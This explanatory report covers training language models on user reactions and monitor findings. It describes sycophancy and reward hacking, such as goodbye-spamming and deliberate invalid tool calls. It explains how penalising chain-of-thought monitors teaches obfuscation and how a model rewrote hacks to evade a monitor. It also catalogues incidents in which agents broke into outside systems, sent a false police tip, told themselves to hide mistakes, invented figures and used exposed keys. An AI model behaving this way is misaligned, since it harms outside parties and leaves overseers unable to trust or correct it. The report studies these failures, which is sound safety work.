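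Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters also became more harmful, so the result did not depend on one model. However, the researchers designed the simulated users to reward bad behaviour, and they acknowledge that the task about trying harmful actions was unrealistic. The experiment is good evidence that this kind of training can produce targeted manipulation, but it provides little evidence about how often this happens with real users, most of whom have other sources of advice and can change their minds.

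### What happened when companies trained on live use?

Han and colleagues tested rewards based on real users' heart reactions. They trained three versions of a Llama 3 model, varying only the weight on predicted hearts and keeping the weights on helpfulness and safety at 0.7 and 0.3. They then compared the versions in an A/B test with at least a million prompts each.

| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts received | Change in helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
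|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The increases in hearts are small in absolute terms. A million responses from the original model would receive about 1,000 hearts, compared with about 1,100 and 1,280 for the other two. The 9.7% increase is also uncertain and could be anywhere from about 1% to 19%.

The models had become more cheerful and had also learned to say goodbye. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive a heart, because people often gave hearts at the end of a conversation. The model with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye in every response, even when the user was still talking. Both new models also asked about half as many follow-up questions. This is reward hacking, because ending a conversation can attract hearts without making the conversation better.

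Nie and colleagues rely less on users' reactions because they found them noisy even after filtering. Their main reward comes from annotators' comparisons. Of the users' reactions, they ended up using only predictions of replies and thumbs up, and only to help select training examples.

In week-long A/B tests, seven of the eight models that Meta released after the product's launch increased engagement. The largest gains were 8.8% in how widely people used the characters and 19.4% in how much active users engaged with them. But Meta set out to increase engagement, so these figures don't show whether users were better off.

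The exception was version 12, whose users did 2.9% less. Before release, the reward model had scored its responses higher than the previous version's 70.7% of the time on users' prompts, but only 43.7% of the time on prompts from internal testers. Version 12 had learned to get high scores from the reward model on one kind of conversation without becoming more engaging in general. Meta now treats a preference rate above 65% as a warning sign.

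#### Learning from programmers

Reactions to code should be harder to earn through flattery, because the code has to work. Cursor makes a code editor that suggests what a programmer might type next, and it trains the suggestion model on whether people accept its suggestions. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, give a simplified version of the reward: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If p is the chance that the user accepts, the expected reward for making a suggestion is:

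0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore does best by making a suggestion only if the chance that the user will accept it is above 25%. At the time, the model handled more than 400 million requests a day, and Cursor could release a new version and collect the data for the next one within two hours. The speed matters because this kind of training needs reactions to the current model, and reactions to an older version can push it in the wrong direction.

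The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If the 28% is a relative increase, users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). The main benefit was fewer interruptions from unwanted suggestions.

Cursor later applied the method to Composer, a coding agent. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (March 2026), report that they can release an improved version as often as every five hours. In an A/B test, users kept 2.28% more of the agent's edits and sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied messages, and the agent responded 10.3% faster. Cursor gives no margins of error for these fairly small improvements.

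Composer also found two ways to avoid bad scores. One relied on Cursor's practice of discarding any example that contained an invalid tool call. When Composer was likely to fail a task, it learned to make an invalid call deliberately so that the failure would not count. For instance, if attempting a hard task would earn −0.6 on average, an invalid call that earns nothing is the better choice. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

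Composer also learned to ask questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it had not written. Asking is sometimes right, but nothing in the reward limited how often Composer did it, and the share of responses with edits fell sharply. The engineers noticed the drop in their monitoring and changed the reward.

Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in live training than in a simulation, because real users want their work done and will react badly if it isn't. This is plausible for code that fails, but much less so for flattery, which users may reward. Even at Cursor, engineers had to notice and correct the falling edit rate. Frequent releases also leave less time to notice problems. OpenAI needed about three days to recognise the fault in GPT-4o. At one release every five hours, 14 more versions would have come out in that time.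 Cursor runs automated tests before each release, but OpenAI also ran such tests before releasing the faulty version of GPT-4o.

#### Learning from corrections

A correction contains more information than a rating, because it shows what the user wanted instead. *Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses corrections to train a code-completion model at Tencent Cloud. The system records the code before and after the user's cursor and waits until the user has finished working there. It then takes the code now between those two sections as the correct answer, uses a language model to trim it to a sensible length, and trains the completion model to produce it.

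Over five months, the share of suggestions that Tencent Cloud's own programmers accepted rose from 25.7% to 35.7%. Among outside users, it rose from 25.0% to 37.6%, so the model had learned more than the habits of one company's staff. The team kept improving other parts of its process during those months, so it is hard to say how much each change helped.

Sometimes the model should suggest nothing, so the training data also includes empty answers. With too many of these, the model made no suggestion when it could have helped. In a set of 50,000 examples, one empty answer for every ten others worked best. Dong and colleagues also warn that the user's final code may be a quick workaround, which the model would then learn to treat as correct.

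For ordinary chat, *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) describes a way to train models on users' follow-up messages without ratings or a reward model. The method compares the model's original response with the response it would have given if it had seen the user's next message, and trains the model towards the second. Training on WildChat conversations improved the model's scores on standard tests of alignment and following instructions. The method could still encourage flattery. If a user insists that a correct answer is wrong, the second response may agree with the user, and training would then teach the model to respond that way from the start.

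### How well might the remedies work?

After withdrawing the GPT-4o update, OpenAI promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. Waiting longer for feedback should help when users discover a problem only later. For example, someone may thank a chatbot for a booking and then find out at the airport that it doesn't exist. But it won't help if the user never learns that the chatbot's advice was wrong.

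Long-term feedback is also harder to use in training. Han and colleagues found that signals such as whether a user comes back are difficult to predict from a single response. A user may also come back because they have become dependent on the chatbot. Williams and colleagues report that some researchers expect manipulation to get worse when training rewards results over a longer period. Williams's team tried rewarding up to ten steps of a conversation, but training was too unstable to settle the question. Long-term feedback may therefore be more useful for checking a model than for training it, since a model can't learn to exploit a measure that its developer keeps out of the reward.

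Separate tests for flattery would have filled an obvious gap in OpenAI's process. But the 2024 experiment suggests that general tests are not enough, because a model may flatter only certain people. Developers should also test models on conversations like those they were trained on, and compare results for different kinds of users.

Shapira and colleagues would build the check into training by subtracting a penalty whenever the model agrees with a user who is wrong:

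corrected reward = reward − λ × agreement

In the invented example with a weight of 0.5, a penalty (λ) of 0.02 cancels the flattering response's advantage and keeps its share at 20%. The penalty stops training from making flattery more common, but doesn't remove flattery that was already there. Shapira and colleagues proved that their penalty is the smallest correction that achieves this, though they have not tried it in training. It also requires a detector that can reliably tell when a response agrees with the user, which is difficult because users often only imply their beliefs. The model might also learn to exploit the detector's mistakes, a risk with any penalty based on a monitor.

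Limiting the weight of ratings is the simplest remedy, and Han and colleagues found it effective against the most obvious reward hacking. At a weight of 0.1, they saw no repeated goodbyes, but the share of responses containing "bye" still nearly tripled. They suggest rewarding predicted hearts only when a response also scores well on helpfulness, but have not tested this.

No single weight is safe for every prompt, because the threshold depends on the responses:

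threshold = difference in quality ÷ difference in approval

In the invented example, the threshold is 0.08 ÷ 0.20, or 0.4. If the flattering response were only 0.02 worse on quality, the threshold would fall to 0.1. Flattery is therefore most likely to win when its harm barely lowers the quality score, as might happen when a user wants encouragement to make a bad decision.

Having annotators rather than users judge the responses avoids some of these problems. A model usually has no information about the annotator who will score it, so it cannot adapt to that person's weaknesses as it can to a user's. But annotators cost money, have their own biases, and may not know whether the advice worked. A company could use users' reactions to find conversations that may have gone wrong, then ask independent reviewers what the model should have done.

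## Can a monitor's findings be used to train the model?

Developers use monitors' findings in training, but mostly indirectly. Once reviewers have confirmed a failure, the developer can look for its cause and correct that. Or it can penalise the model during training whenever the monitor flags something, without finding the cause. A direct penalty is quick to set up, but it can make the monitor much worse at finding the behaviour.

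| Response | What it changes | How to check that it worked |
|---|---|---|
| Repair the training task that rewarded the failure | What earns the model a reward | Look for the behaviour in other tasks and in real use |
| Add examples of correct behaviour | What the model has learned to do in that situation | Test the model on new situations of the same kind, and for the opposite mistake |
| Add a test that blocks release | Which models reach users | Confirm that the faulty model fails the test, then compare later results with real traffic |
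| Add a filter | Which outputs and actions take effect (the model stays the same) | Have people read a random sample of what the filter let through |
| Penalise whatever the monitor flags | The model's behaviour, how visible that behaviour is, or both | Measure the behaviour in a way that does not depend on the monitor |

### Choosing a response

Anthropic's response depends on the kind of failure, according to its April 2026 risk document. For simple faults, such as refusing too many requests, it adds training examples. If a model has learned to cheat at a training task, the company repairs the task. For subtler problems, it tries to find the cause first. For example, when Claude was refusing too many requests about AI safety research, Anthropic traced the refusals to stylistic features of the prompts. It then corrected an imbalance in other training data. It used no safety research requests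 in the repair, so they remained a fair test of whether it had worked.

Repairing tasks can take a lot of work. In April 2026, Anthropic stopped all changes to its reinforcement learning tasks for about a month. It flagged more than 10% of them for problems such as reward hacking and broken setups, and reinstated them only after they were fixed. Two months earlier, it had discarded three days of Claude Mythos Preview's training because the model had begun writing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that mentioned no reviewer, and adding excessive disclaimers to exploit a reward for honesty. Human reviewers sometimes dismissed the monitors' correct flags as false alarms, which left flawed tasks in training for longer.

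Anthropic also added new training tasks after an early version of Mythos Preview took destructive or unauthorised steps while employees were using it. The tasks tempt the model to behave this way and penalise it if it does. Some start after the misbehaviour has happened, so that the model learns to admit it and avoid making things worse. None of them rewards the model for finishing the work, since that could reward less visible forms of the misbehaviour.

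A sensible correction can still make a model behave worse. According to Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, which Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* quotes at length, a bug in a later dataset trained a model to misbehave as well as to report its misbehaviour. Anthropic retrained the model from a point before the bug, and the result became Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5.

A monitor's findings can be used to improve release tests and check filters, neither of which changes the model. After finding that Claude models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity evaluations, Anthropic added a test that can be solved only by going outside the permitted targets. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of attempts, and two newer models did so in roughly 30%. Anthropic also checked its filters against the three incidents it had studied most closely. The filter that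 blocks dangerous actions in products such as Claude Code would have stopped two of them.

A filter can act as a penalty if it runs during training. If it ends a task before the model can earn the reward, training will favour behaviour that does not trigger the filter. Anthropic modified the classifier it runs in its training environments to avoid this, but has not published the details.

### Why the monitor's own score cannot settle the matter

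Leaving false alarms aside, a fall in flags can mean that the model misbehaves less or that the monitor misses more, as in OpenAI's comparison of Astra and Sol. Suppose a model cheats in 1,000 of 10,000 coding tasks, and a monitor with 95% recall flags 950 of them. The developer then trains the model further with a penalty for each flag, and the monitor now flags only 95. The model could be cheating in just 100 tasks, with the monitor's recall still at 95%, or it could be cheating in 1,000 as before, with recall down to 9.5%.

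Training can produce either result because it makes rewarded behaviour more common. The penalty removes the reward from the 950 cases that the monitor caught, but the 50 it missed are still rewarded. If the developer discarded the flagged solutions instead, those 50 would make up about 0.6% of the remainder. Repeated training can increase that share. In a simple model where undetected cheating receives twice as much reward as honest work, the odds of cheating double with every round, and after eight rounds it would account for more than half of the solutions. If honest work receives more reward, repeated training reduces the cheating.

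### OpenAI's experiment in March 2025

Baker, Huizinga and colleagues tested this at OpenAI in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*. They first used GPT-4o to monitor a stronger model during its training on coding tasks. The stronger model had found two ways to skip the tests its code was supposed to pass. The monitor caught 95% of these cases when it could read the chain of thought, but 60% when it saw only the model's actions and outputs.

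The researchers then trained two versions of a less advanced model on tasks where it could edit the tests, although they had instructed it not to. They rewarded one version for passing the tests and the other for passing them without triggering a GPT-4o monitor that read its chain of thought. Independently of the monitor, they counted a solution as cheating if it passed the edited tests but failed once they had undone the edits.

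Without the penalty, the model cheated more and more, but it wrote about this so openly that the monitor's recall approached 100%. With the penalty, it cheated less and produced more honest solutions, but it still cheated at a significant rate, and the monitor's recall fell almost to zero. A developer relying only on the monitor would have thought the cheating had almost stopped.

Baker and colleagues also compared the two models after rejecting the solutions that the monitor flagged. Early in training, the penalised model solved more tasks honestly than the other model and cheated no more often. About a quarter of the way through, its cheating rose quickly. A developer could stop training before that point, but only with an independent count of the cheating, which developers usually lack outside an experiment.

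The monitor in this test could not see the model's actions, and Baker and colleagues acknowledge that a monitor that could see them would have caught such simple cheating. The experiment therefore shows that a penalty can ruin a monitor that relies on written reasoning, but it provides less evidence about monitors that also check the model's actions.

### Google's accidental penalty

More recent evidence comes from a mistake at Google, which accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to a model's written reasoning. The company described the episode in October 2026 in Dragan and Popa's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* and in the longer *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*. It was a small training run that did not contribute to any production model. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes three figures from the report, and they measure different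 things:

- Terms related to cheating became 61% less frequent over the course of training. This measures the model's language, not how many shortcuts it took or how many of them it openly discussed.
- The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% at the end. This is a share of the shortcuts, not of all tasks.
- Features of the solutions that are associated with cheating became 26% more common.

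If the model took 1,000 shortcuts at the start, and the last figure reflects a true increase to 1,260, the shortcuts it did not mention would have risen from 112 to about 459, while those it did mention would have fallen 10%, from 888 to about 801. Someone tracking only the language would have seen a 61% improvement while the behaviour was getting worse.

In a comparable run where the reasoning no longer counted towards the reward, the language stayed roughly the same, which suggests that the penalty caused the change. The effect was milder than in OpenAI's experiment, since at the end the model still mentioned almost two thirds of its shortcuts.

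Google uses its monitors' findings to decide which training environments to strengthen. It avoids training directly against the monitors or using their output as a training signal, according to a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *Gemini 4 Argon*.

### Reasoning exposed to grading at Anthropic

Anthropic made a related mistake in several training runs. The software that calculated rewards could see the model's chain of thought, which influenced the training. The August risk report estimates that this affected 5.1% of training episodes (attempts at a task) for Mythos Preview, 2.7% for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 1.4% for Opus 4.7, 0.27% for Opus 4.8 and 0.2% for Opus 4.6. In April, the company had estimated about 8% for Mythos Preview.

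These percentages measure how often the reward calculation had access to the reasoning, not how often it penalised something the model had written, so they are not comparable with Google's figures. Anthropic says it has previously believed that it had removed almost all the leaks and then found more, so Mowshowitz treats the estimates as lower bounds. He says the company thinks the exposure substantially reduced how much a monitor can learn from Mythos Preview's reasoning, based on a test in which models attempt a secret side task.

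The AI safety group Redwood Research says in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* that the larger leaks should have been easy to find. It suggests inspecting exactly what the reward calculation received in 100 random episodes. If 8% of episodes have the fault, the chance of missing it is 0.92^100, or about 1 in 4,200. If only 0.2% have it, the chance is 82%, so finding the smaller leaks would take a much bigger audit. Redwood also proposes an automatic check that changes the reasoning, leaves the rest of the trajectory alone and tests whether the reward changes.

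Closing these leaks may not be enough. One of the post's authors suspects that Claude's reasoning reveals less than that of OpenAI's models mainly because Claude carries habits over from its ordinary output into its chain of thought. Claude sometimes does its thinking in that output, which training does grade.

### Keeping some monitors out of training

Mowshowitz's *The Most Forbidden Technique* states the usual rule, which is never to train on the signal that tells you whether a model is misbehaving. Anthropic follows a version of it that resembles the way researchers keep test data separate from training data:

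1. A monitor, an audit or a report from real use reveals a problem.
2. Staff build a small, fixed test that recreates the problem, and use it to compare possible corrections.
3. They train the model on a third set of data, which differs from both the test and the original cases.
4. They run the original monitors again. Because nobody used these to develop the correction, a better result is more likely to reflect better behaviour.

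This makes the monitors a fairer measure but does not make them accurate. When Anthropic ran monitors that read the chain of thought on the Mythos 5 incident, the monitors missed it. The model had written that it was in a simulation, and the monitors treated this as true.

Repeatedly choosing models that pass a monitor can also select for faults the monitor misses. Suppose a developer keeps revising a faulty model until one version passes, and the monitor passes every version that is fixed but also 10% of those that are not. If the developer understands the cause and each revision has a 50% chance of fixing it, a version that passes is fixed about 91% of the time. If the developer is guessing and each revision has only a 2% chance, a version that passes is fixed only 17% of the time. A pass is therefore much stronger evidence of a fix when the developer can explain why the correction should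 work, which is a good reason to look for the cause first.

Choosing between finished models is much weaker than training on flags, though. Picking one of 16 candidates can transfer at most 4 bits (log₂ 16) of information from the monitor to the model, while a yes-or-no flag on each of a million training episodes can transfer up to a million bits.

Anthropic tested how well its training monitor withstands repeated attempts to evade it. The monitor reliably caught about 90% of a set of realistic reward hacks. Mythos Preview then rewrote transcripts of hacks that the monitor had caught. After one attempt, the monitor still flagged all of them often enough to count as a severe issue. After up to 50 attempts with access to the monitor's reasoning, about 40% fell below that level. Anthropic considers the 50-attempt test unrealistically hard because it does not train against this monitor. But the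 result suggests that a monitor can be reliable when a model first encounters it and much less reliable after many rounds of feedback.

Repairing training tasks also selects somewhat for cheating that the monitor misses. If a developer repairs only the tasks that its monitor flags, the tasks that reward less visible cheating stay in training. Baker and colleagues raised this possibility about OpenAI's own practice but had found no evidence of it.

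### The case for training on the findings anyway

A developer that ignored its monitors' findings would keep training on tasks it knew were faulty. To test the effect, Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 real tasks that reward cheating. In simulations, this model broke out of its test environment, attacked other organisations' systems and tampered with its own reward. None of the publicly available Anthropic models tested misbehaved to the same degree. Leaving such tasks alone therefore seems to do much more harm than the slight selection that comes from repairing them.

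There is also some evidence that corrections carry over to new situations. Anthropic found that adding training tasks aimed at good behaviour reduced biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies continuing. It measured this with a test it had kept out of training.

Training can even make a model's reasoning more informative. Turpin, Arditi and colleagues, in *Verbalize Chain of Thought Reasoning* (2025), first taught a model to admit when a hint in the prompt had influenced its answer. They then used reinforcement learning to reward it for following hints to wrong answers. Afterwards, 6% of its responses were undetected reward hacks, compared with 88% for a model that had skipped the first step. The first step made the cheating easier to detect but did not stop it, so the developer would still have to fix the tasks.

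The argument for direct penalties is weaker, but Baker and colleagues' penalised model cheated less overall than the unpenalised one. A penalty could be worthwhile if the developer applies it lightly, has another way to count the behaviour and can do without the monitor.

Outside tests can provide such a count. For example, the security startup Gray Swan has published a benchmark that records how often agents cheat in 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, at 0.8%, while Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 each cheated 4.1% of the time, according to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. If developers start choosing which models to release by their scores on this benchmark, it will gradually become less independent too.

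## How have past failures come to light, and how long did it take?

The failures below took from a few days to about seven months to be noticed, and the people affected sometimes waited weeks longer to hear about them. Most of the dates come from the companies. OpenAI gave one general explanation for the six cases it disclosed on 16 September 2026 (the last six rows), so the final column is vague for some of them.

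| Case | Where it arose | When it happened | Who noticed | When those affected or the public heard | What failed to catch or stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air Canada's chatbot invents a refund rule | Customer use | Before a 2024 ruling | The passenger it misled | He found out for himself | Nothing compared its answers with the airline's policies |
| Three faults make Claude's answers worse | Customer use | From 5 August 2025 | Users, early August | By 12 September 2025 | Evaluations, spot checks and small trial releases |
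| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | Testing | 11 July 2026 | Hugging Face by 16 July, OpenAI on 19 July | 21 July 2026 | Misalignment monitors, which were not running on these tests |
| Claude Opus 4.6 breaks into an outside system | Testing | January 2026 | Anthropic, August 2026 | 9 September 2026 | A scan of about 141,000 transcripts |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 sends police a false tip | Testing | 18 July 2026 | Anthropic, 28 September | 7 October 2026 | Instructions that did not forbid submitting forms |
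| A model adds rogue instructions to its own summaries | Training | August 2026 | OpenAI, 9 August | 16 September 2026 | Security controls |
| GPT-5.6 Sol tells itself to hide mistakes | Training | By July 2026 | OpenAI, 9 July | 16 September 2026 | Security controls |
| A model uses an exposed key, then invents earnings figures | Training or testing | By May 2026 | OpenAI, 25 May | 16 September 2026 | Security controls |
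| A model uploads a file so that it can cite it | Testing | October 2025 | OpenAI, 25 May 2026 | 16 September 2026 | Security controls |
| Models swap answers through a software store | Training | By May 2026 | OpenAI, 25 May | 16 September 2026 | Separation between training samples |
| Agents share a workbook on a public website | Training or testing | April 2026 | OpenAI, by September | 16 September 2026 | An instruction to use only local files |

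### Failures that users noticed first

Air Canada's customer service chatbot told a grieving passenger that he could apply for a bereavement fare after his trip. The airline had no such policy, and a tribunal in British Columbia held it liable. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) points out that no part of the system checked the chatbot's claims against the airline's policies before customers saw them. That left the customer to discover the mistake.

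A fault that affects many people a little can be harder to recognise. In early August 2025, some Claude users began complaining that its answers had got worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces the problem to three faults in the systems that run the model:

- From 5 August, some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer conversations. This affected 0.8% of requests at first. A routine change on 29 August made it much worse, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16%.
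- From 25 August, a wrong setting occasionally made very unlikely tokens likely, so an English answer might suddenly contain a Thai word.
- In the same week, new code exposed a bug that sometimes removed the most probable next token from consideration. A workaround from December 2024 had been hiding this bug, and engineers removed it because they thought they had fixed the cause.

Anthropic opened an investigation in late August, about three weeks after the first fault. The early complaints had looked like the usual variation in feedback, and each fault caused different symptoms on different platforms. The routing fault also affected some users badly while others saw nothing wrong, because once a conversation had gone to the wrong server, later messages in it usually went there too.

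The company's evaluations missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. A small fault is also hard to see in a test score. Suppose a model answers 80% of test questions correctly, but only 60% when a request goes to the wrong server. If 0.8% of requests are misrouted, the score falls to 79.84%, while on a test of 1,000 questions chance alone typically moves it by about 1.3 percentage points. In the worst hour, when 16% of requests were misrouted, the score would fall to 76.8%, but only a test sent through the live routing during that hour would show the drop. Anthropic has since said it will run quality tests continuously on its production systems.

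Privacy rules also slowed the investigation. They limit how and when Anthropic's engineers can open users' conversations, especially those that users haven't submitted as feedback, so the engineers couldn't examine many of the bad answers they needed to reproduce the faults. Anthropic does not estimate how long this delayed the investigation, and it considers its reliance on noisy evaluations the more fundamental problem. It plans to build tools for investigating users' reports without weakening privacy.

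On 12 September, Anthropic told users in *Model output quality* (2025), a page of status updates, that it had found the causes and taken steps against each. It published the full account on 17 September, 43 days after the first fault began. OpenAI took about three days to recognise the flattery in GPT-4o, which had reached all of ChatGPT's users at once and was easy to see.

### Failures that victims and outsiders noticed

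Warning signs of the break-in at Hugging Face appeared weeks before the security response in July. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that an agent in a training run left a note for other agents in an internal store of software packages on 12 May, and that an agent used the store to reach the internet on 26 May. An internal team saw both kinds of behaviour in late May, but the people who led the July response did not know how significant this behaviour was.

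On 4 July, heavy traffic from the agents knocked the store offline. The security team closed the weaknesses it had found and rebuilt the store, which happened to wipe the agents' messages. OpenAI then restarted its cybersecurity tests. By 8 July, the agents were exchanging messages and reaching the internet again, and on 11 July they broke into Hugging Face's systems.

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. OpenAI began investigating after a security alert on 19 July about unusual use of credentials, and staff linked this activity to the intrusion the next day. OpenAI notified Hugging Face and the public on 21 July.

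That alert came 8 days after the break-in and 54 days after the first unintended use of the internet. The longer delay is more useful for judging the monitoring, because OpenAI could still have prevented the break-in during most of that time. A later replay suggests that OpenAI's current monitors would have given more than a day's warning.

In another case, OpenAI knew what had happened but chose not to publish it. Researchers led by the Nightingale Collective found about 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a German wiki for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. They reconstructed deleted pages from the wiki's edit history and published their findings on 4 September 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). OpenAI acknowledged the episode the next day.

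The agents had taken over the wiki that spring. According to CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain*, OpenAI said it had stayed silent because the activity was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported. CNA also reports that OpenAI acknowledged some other incidents only after third parties had made them public, including an intrusion into RubyGems, a repository of software packages. Outsiders could investigate the wiki because it kept a public record of edits. They would have had much less chance of investigating an agent that misbehaved on a private server.

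### Failures found in old transcripts

In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three cases in which Claude had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests. It had found them by scanning about 141,000 transcripts of tests that it believed had involved internet access. The scan left out a separate batch, according to SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident*. That batch, which Anthropic came across in August while gathering material for METR, contained a fourth break-in, carried out in January by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

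The scan had missed the case because of a gap in coverage, so a more accurate monitor would have missed it too. Without METR's review, the case might have gone unnoticed for longer. Anthropic's later sweep covered 481 million transcripts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*.

More cases emerged on 9 October. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of behaviour: exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting sensitive forms on real websites, getting around a token or fee that protected data, and using link shorteners to evade limits on a web tool. Some of the websites belonged to federal, state or local government agencies.

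Most of these cases arose in evaluations, but at least one came from ordinary work. While a company researcher was using Claude Mythos 5, the model found that a state agency's public dashboard gave every visitor an access token. Search Engine Journal reported that the model used one of these tokens to query the agency's database without paying.

The false police tip came from a run in which Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing example tasks and carrying them out on randomly chosen web pages. One page described an unsolved murder in Philadelphia. On 18 July, Claude used its form to tell the police that it recalled seeing someone who matched "the description" near a street named on the page, although the page described no suspect. Claude's instructions banned creating accounts, entering personal data and several other actions, but not submitting forms. Anthropic interprets the transcript as Claude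 producing sample text, not trying to deceive anyone.

Anthropic found the tip on 28 September, 72 days after Claude sent it, and stopped the automated tests. It told the police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*. The police system had flagged the message as spam, so it never reached investigators. That limited the harm but also meant nobody at the department had reason to look into its source.

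Most of the 81-day delay passed before Anthropic noticed, and it then took nine days to notify the police. The department called the delay "unacceptable". Anthropic says the cases in its review had minimal real-world impact, but a White House statement called them "unauthorised and fraudulent use of government and other systems", as reported by Ghaffary in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*.

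#### OpenAI's six cases

OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* on 16 September, along with reports on six more cases. All six arose in training or evaluation, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*.

Two failures involved agents' summaries of their own earlier work. In one, an unreleased model added instructions to its summaries to ignore its developer's messages, and OpenAI found 27 affected summaries. In the other, during the training of GPT-5.6 Sol, some copies of the model left themselves instructions to conceal mistakes or invent missing data. They often followed the instructions to conceal mistakes.

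The other four involved outside websites or other agents. One model, while looking up a California county's earnings figures, searched for exposed access keys and used one without permission. When it still could not find the figures, it invented them. Another model had correctly answered a question about lakes but needed a web page to cite, so it uploaded its own file to the internet. In training, models passed requests and answers to one another through the internal software store. A group of agents that had trouble sharing a workbook put it on a public website.

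Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* lists when OpenAI discovered five of the cases. The lakes upload happened in October 2025, and OpenAI discovered it about seven months later, on 25 May 2026. It became public 114 days after that. OpenAI discovered the rogue summaries on 9 August, and they became public 38 days later.

Some of this second delay came from habit. OpenAI had often waited until it could combine several findings in one report or include them in the documentation for a new model, according to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*. Anthropic, Meta and Moonshot AI have been slow too, reporting incidents months after they happened, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*.

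### How often does no alarm go off?

Two studies have tried to measure how many failures trigger no automated warning. Bajaj examined 36 public incidents drawn from court documents, regulators' filings, academic papers, company postmortems and news reports. In 19 of them (53%), no monitoring alert went off, and people learned of the failure through an audit, a manual review or a user's complaint.

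Incidents took a median of 72 hours to detect. The median was 2 hours for infrastructure failures, such as outages, and 720 hours (30 days) for failures of the evaluation system.

The 53% figure depends partly on definitions. Five of the 19 silent incidents were failures of evaluation systems, which Bajaj counts as silent by definition. Without them, the share is 14 of 31, or 45%. The study also treats the British Post Office's Horizon scandal as an AI failure, although Horizon was accounting software introduced in 1999.

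The 36 incidents are also not a random sample. A failure that a monitor catches within minutes is unlikely to end up in court, which makes silent failures look more common than they are. But the sample also leaves out failures that nobody has found, which makes silent failures look less common. Bajaj labelled the incidents alone. A second engineer labelled the type of failure for 20 of them and agreed on every one, but did not check whether the failures were silent.

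The other study followed 22 incidents in a single agent system that produces digests and analyses. A follow-up, *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (Wu, 2026), reports that someone found about 70% of the silent failures by reading the output as an ordinary user would. The system's 4,286 unit tests and 827 other checks kept passing through most of the incidents. The tests checked whether the code worked, but not whether the text was true. In one case, the system turned an error page into a fluent analysis of a "platform crisis".

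In the follow-up, Wu labelled 24 incidents from the same system and judged that 16 left no trace in the text users received. This can still be consistent with the 70%, because human readers also notice when something is missing, such as a daily analysis that never arrived. A grader that receives only finished texts can't detect a missing one.

Wu also built an automated reader to take over some of this work. It recognised all six examples of known failures but none of the four new kinds. In 12 days of live operation it flagged nothing, so its precision in real use is unknown. During development, the reader failed silently ten times.

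Wu designed the system, runs it and labelled the incidents, and Claude helped write the incident reports. Someone who knows a system that well will spot things most users would miss. The 70% represents only about 15 incidents, and a system with better monitoring of its text might have caught more of them automatically. The studies are good evidence that a system can pass its tests, set off no alarms and still fail, but neither percentage measures how much OpenAI's or Anthropic's monitors miss.

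### The "tens of thousands" of incidents

Shortly after OpenAI's September disclosures, Axios reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which their models had bypassed monitors or guardrails. Mother Jones repeated the figure and explained that the companies encourage this behaviour in internal safety tests. Axios's sources said that most of the results are not public and are not known to have caused tangible harm.

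The figure is therefore not a count of break-ins, injured customers or confirmed failures. Some incidents under investigation may turn out to be false alarms or behaviour requested as part of a test. It is also unclear what counts as one incident. OpenAI's 27 altered summaries, for example, could be 27 incidents or one.

The figure can't be turned into a rate either, because the number of tests is unknown. For example, 30,000 incidents would be 6 per 100,000 in 500 million test transcripts, but 600 per 100,000 in 5 million.

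It does suggest that the published cases are a small selection. OpenAI described its six reports as an initial set and warned that they did not reflect the full range or severity of incidents. A person who spent ten minutes reviewing each of 30,000 incidents would need 5,000 hours, or about two and a half years of full-time work.

### Would ordinary security controls have prevented these cases?

Fried and Sabin (2026) report in *OpenAI discloses six new AI safety incidents* that many security experts think basic controls could have prevented many of these incidents. Kai Chen, who leads alignment research at OpenAI, told them it was "a combination" of insufficient controls and models improving faster than the company had expected.

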